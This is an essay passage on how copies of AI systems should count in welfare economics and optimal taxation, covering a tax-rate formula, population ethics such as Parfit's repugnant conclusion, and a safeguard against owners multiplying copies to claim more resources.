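Copying AIs makes it harder to decide who counts. Arbel and colleagues treat copies with the same goals as one agent when assigning liability, but that rule doesn't carry over to welfare, because two people who want the same thing can still both be in pain.

In a small extension of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best tax rate depends on how much the AI's spending counts. Suppose that spending has weight λ relative to people's consumption, and the AI is as patient as people are. The best tax rate is then (1 − β)/(1 + λβ). With β = 0.96, it is 4% if the AI doesn't count and about 2% if it counts as much as all people together. If there are a hundred copies for every person and each copy counts as one person, the rate falls to 0.04%, and people's first payment is about a hundredth of what it would be if the AI didn't count.

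If identical copies count only once, most of that effect disappears. But copies stop being identical as soon as they receive different information, so anyone applying this rule would have to decide how different two copies must be to count separately. It is also unclear whether a copy that runs twice as fast counts twice, or whether pausing a copy harms it.

Pareto efficiency compares outcomes for a fixed set of beings, so it can't judge whether to start a new copy of a digital mind, which adds a being to the set. Comparing total welfare can settle the question, but it favours creating vast numbers of copies whose lives are barely worth living, even if everyone already alive becomes much poorer. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the human version of this the repugnant conclusion. Comparing average welfare avoids that result but implies that adding a happy copy is bad if its life is even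 slightly worse than the average.

If each copy of an AI system had a claim to resources, a company could increase its share by renting computers to run more copies. One safeguard would be to fix how much the system counts in total before anyone knows how many copies will run. The owner would then gain nothing by starting another copy, but if each copy lives a separate life, every new one would reduce how much the others count.
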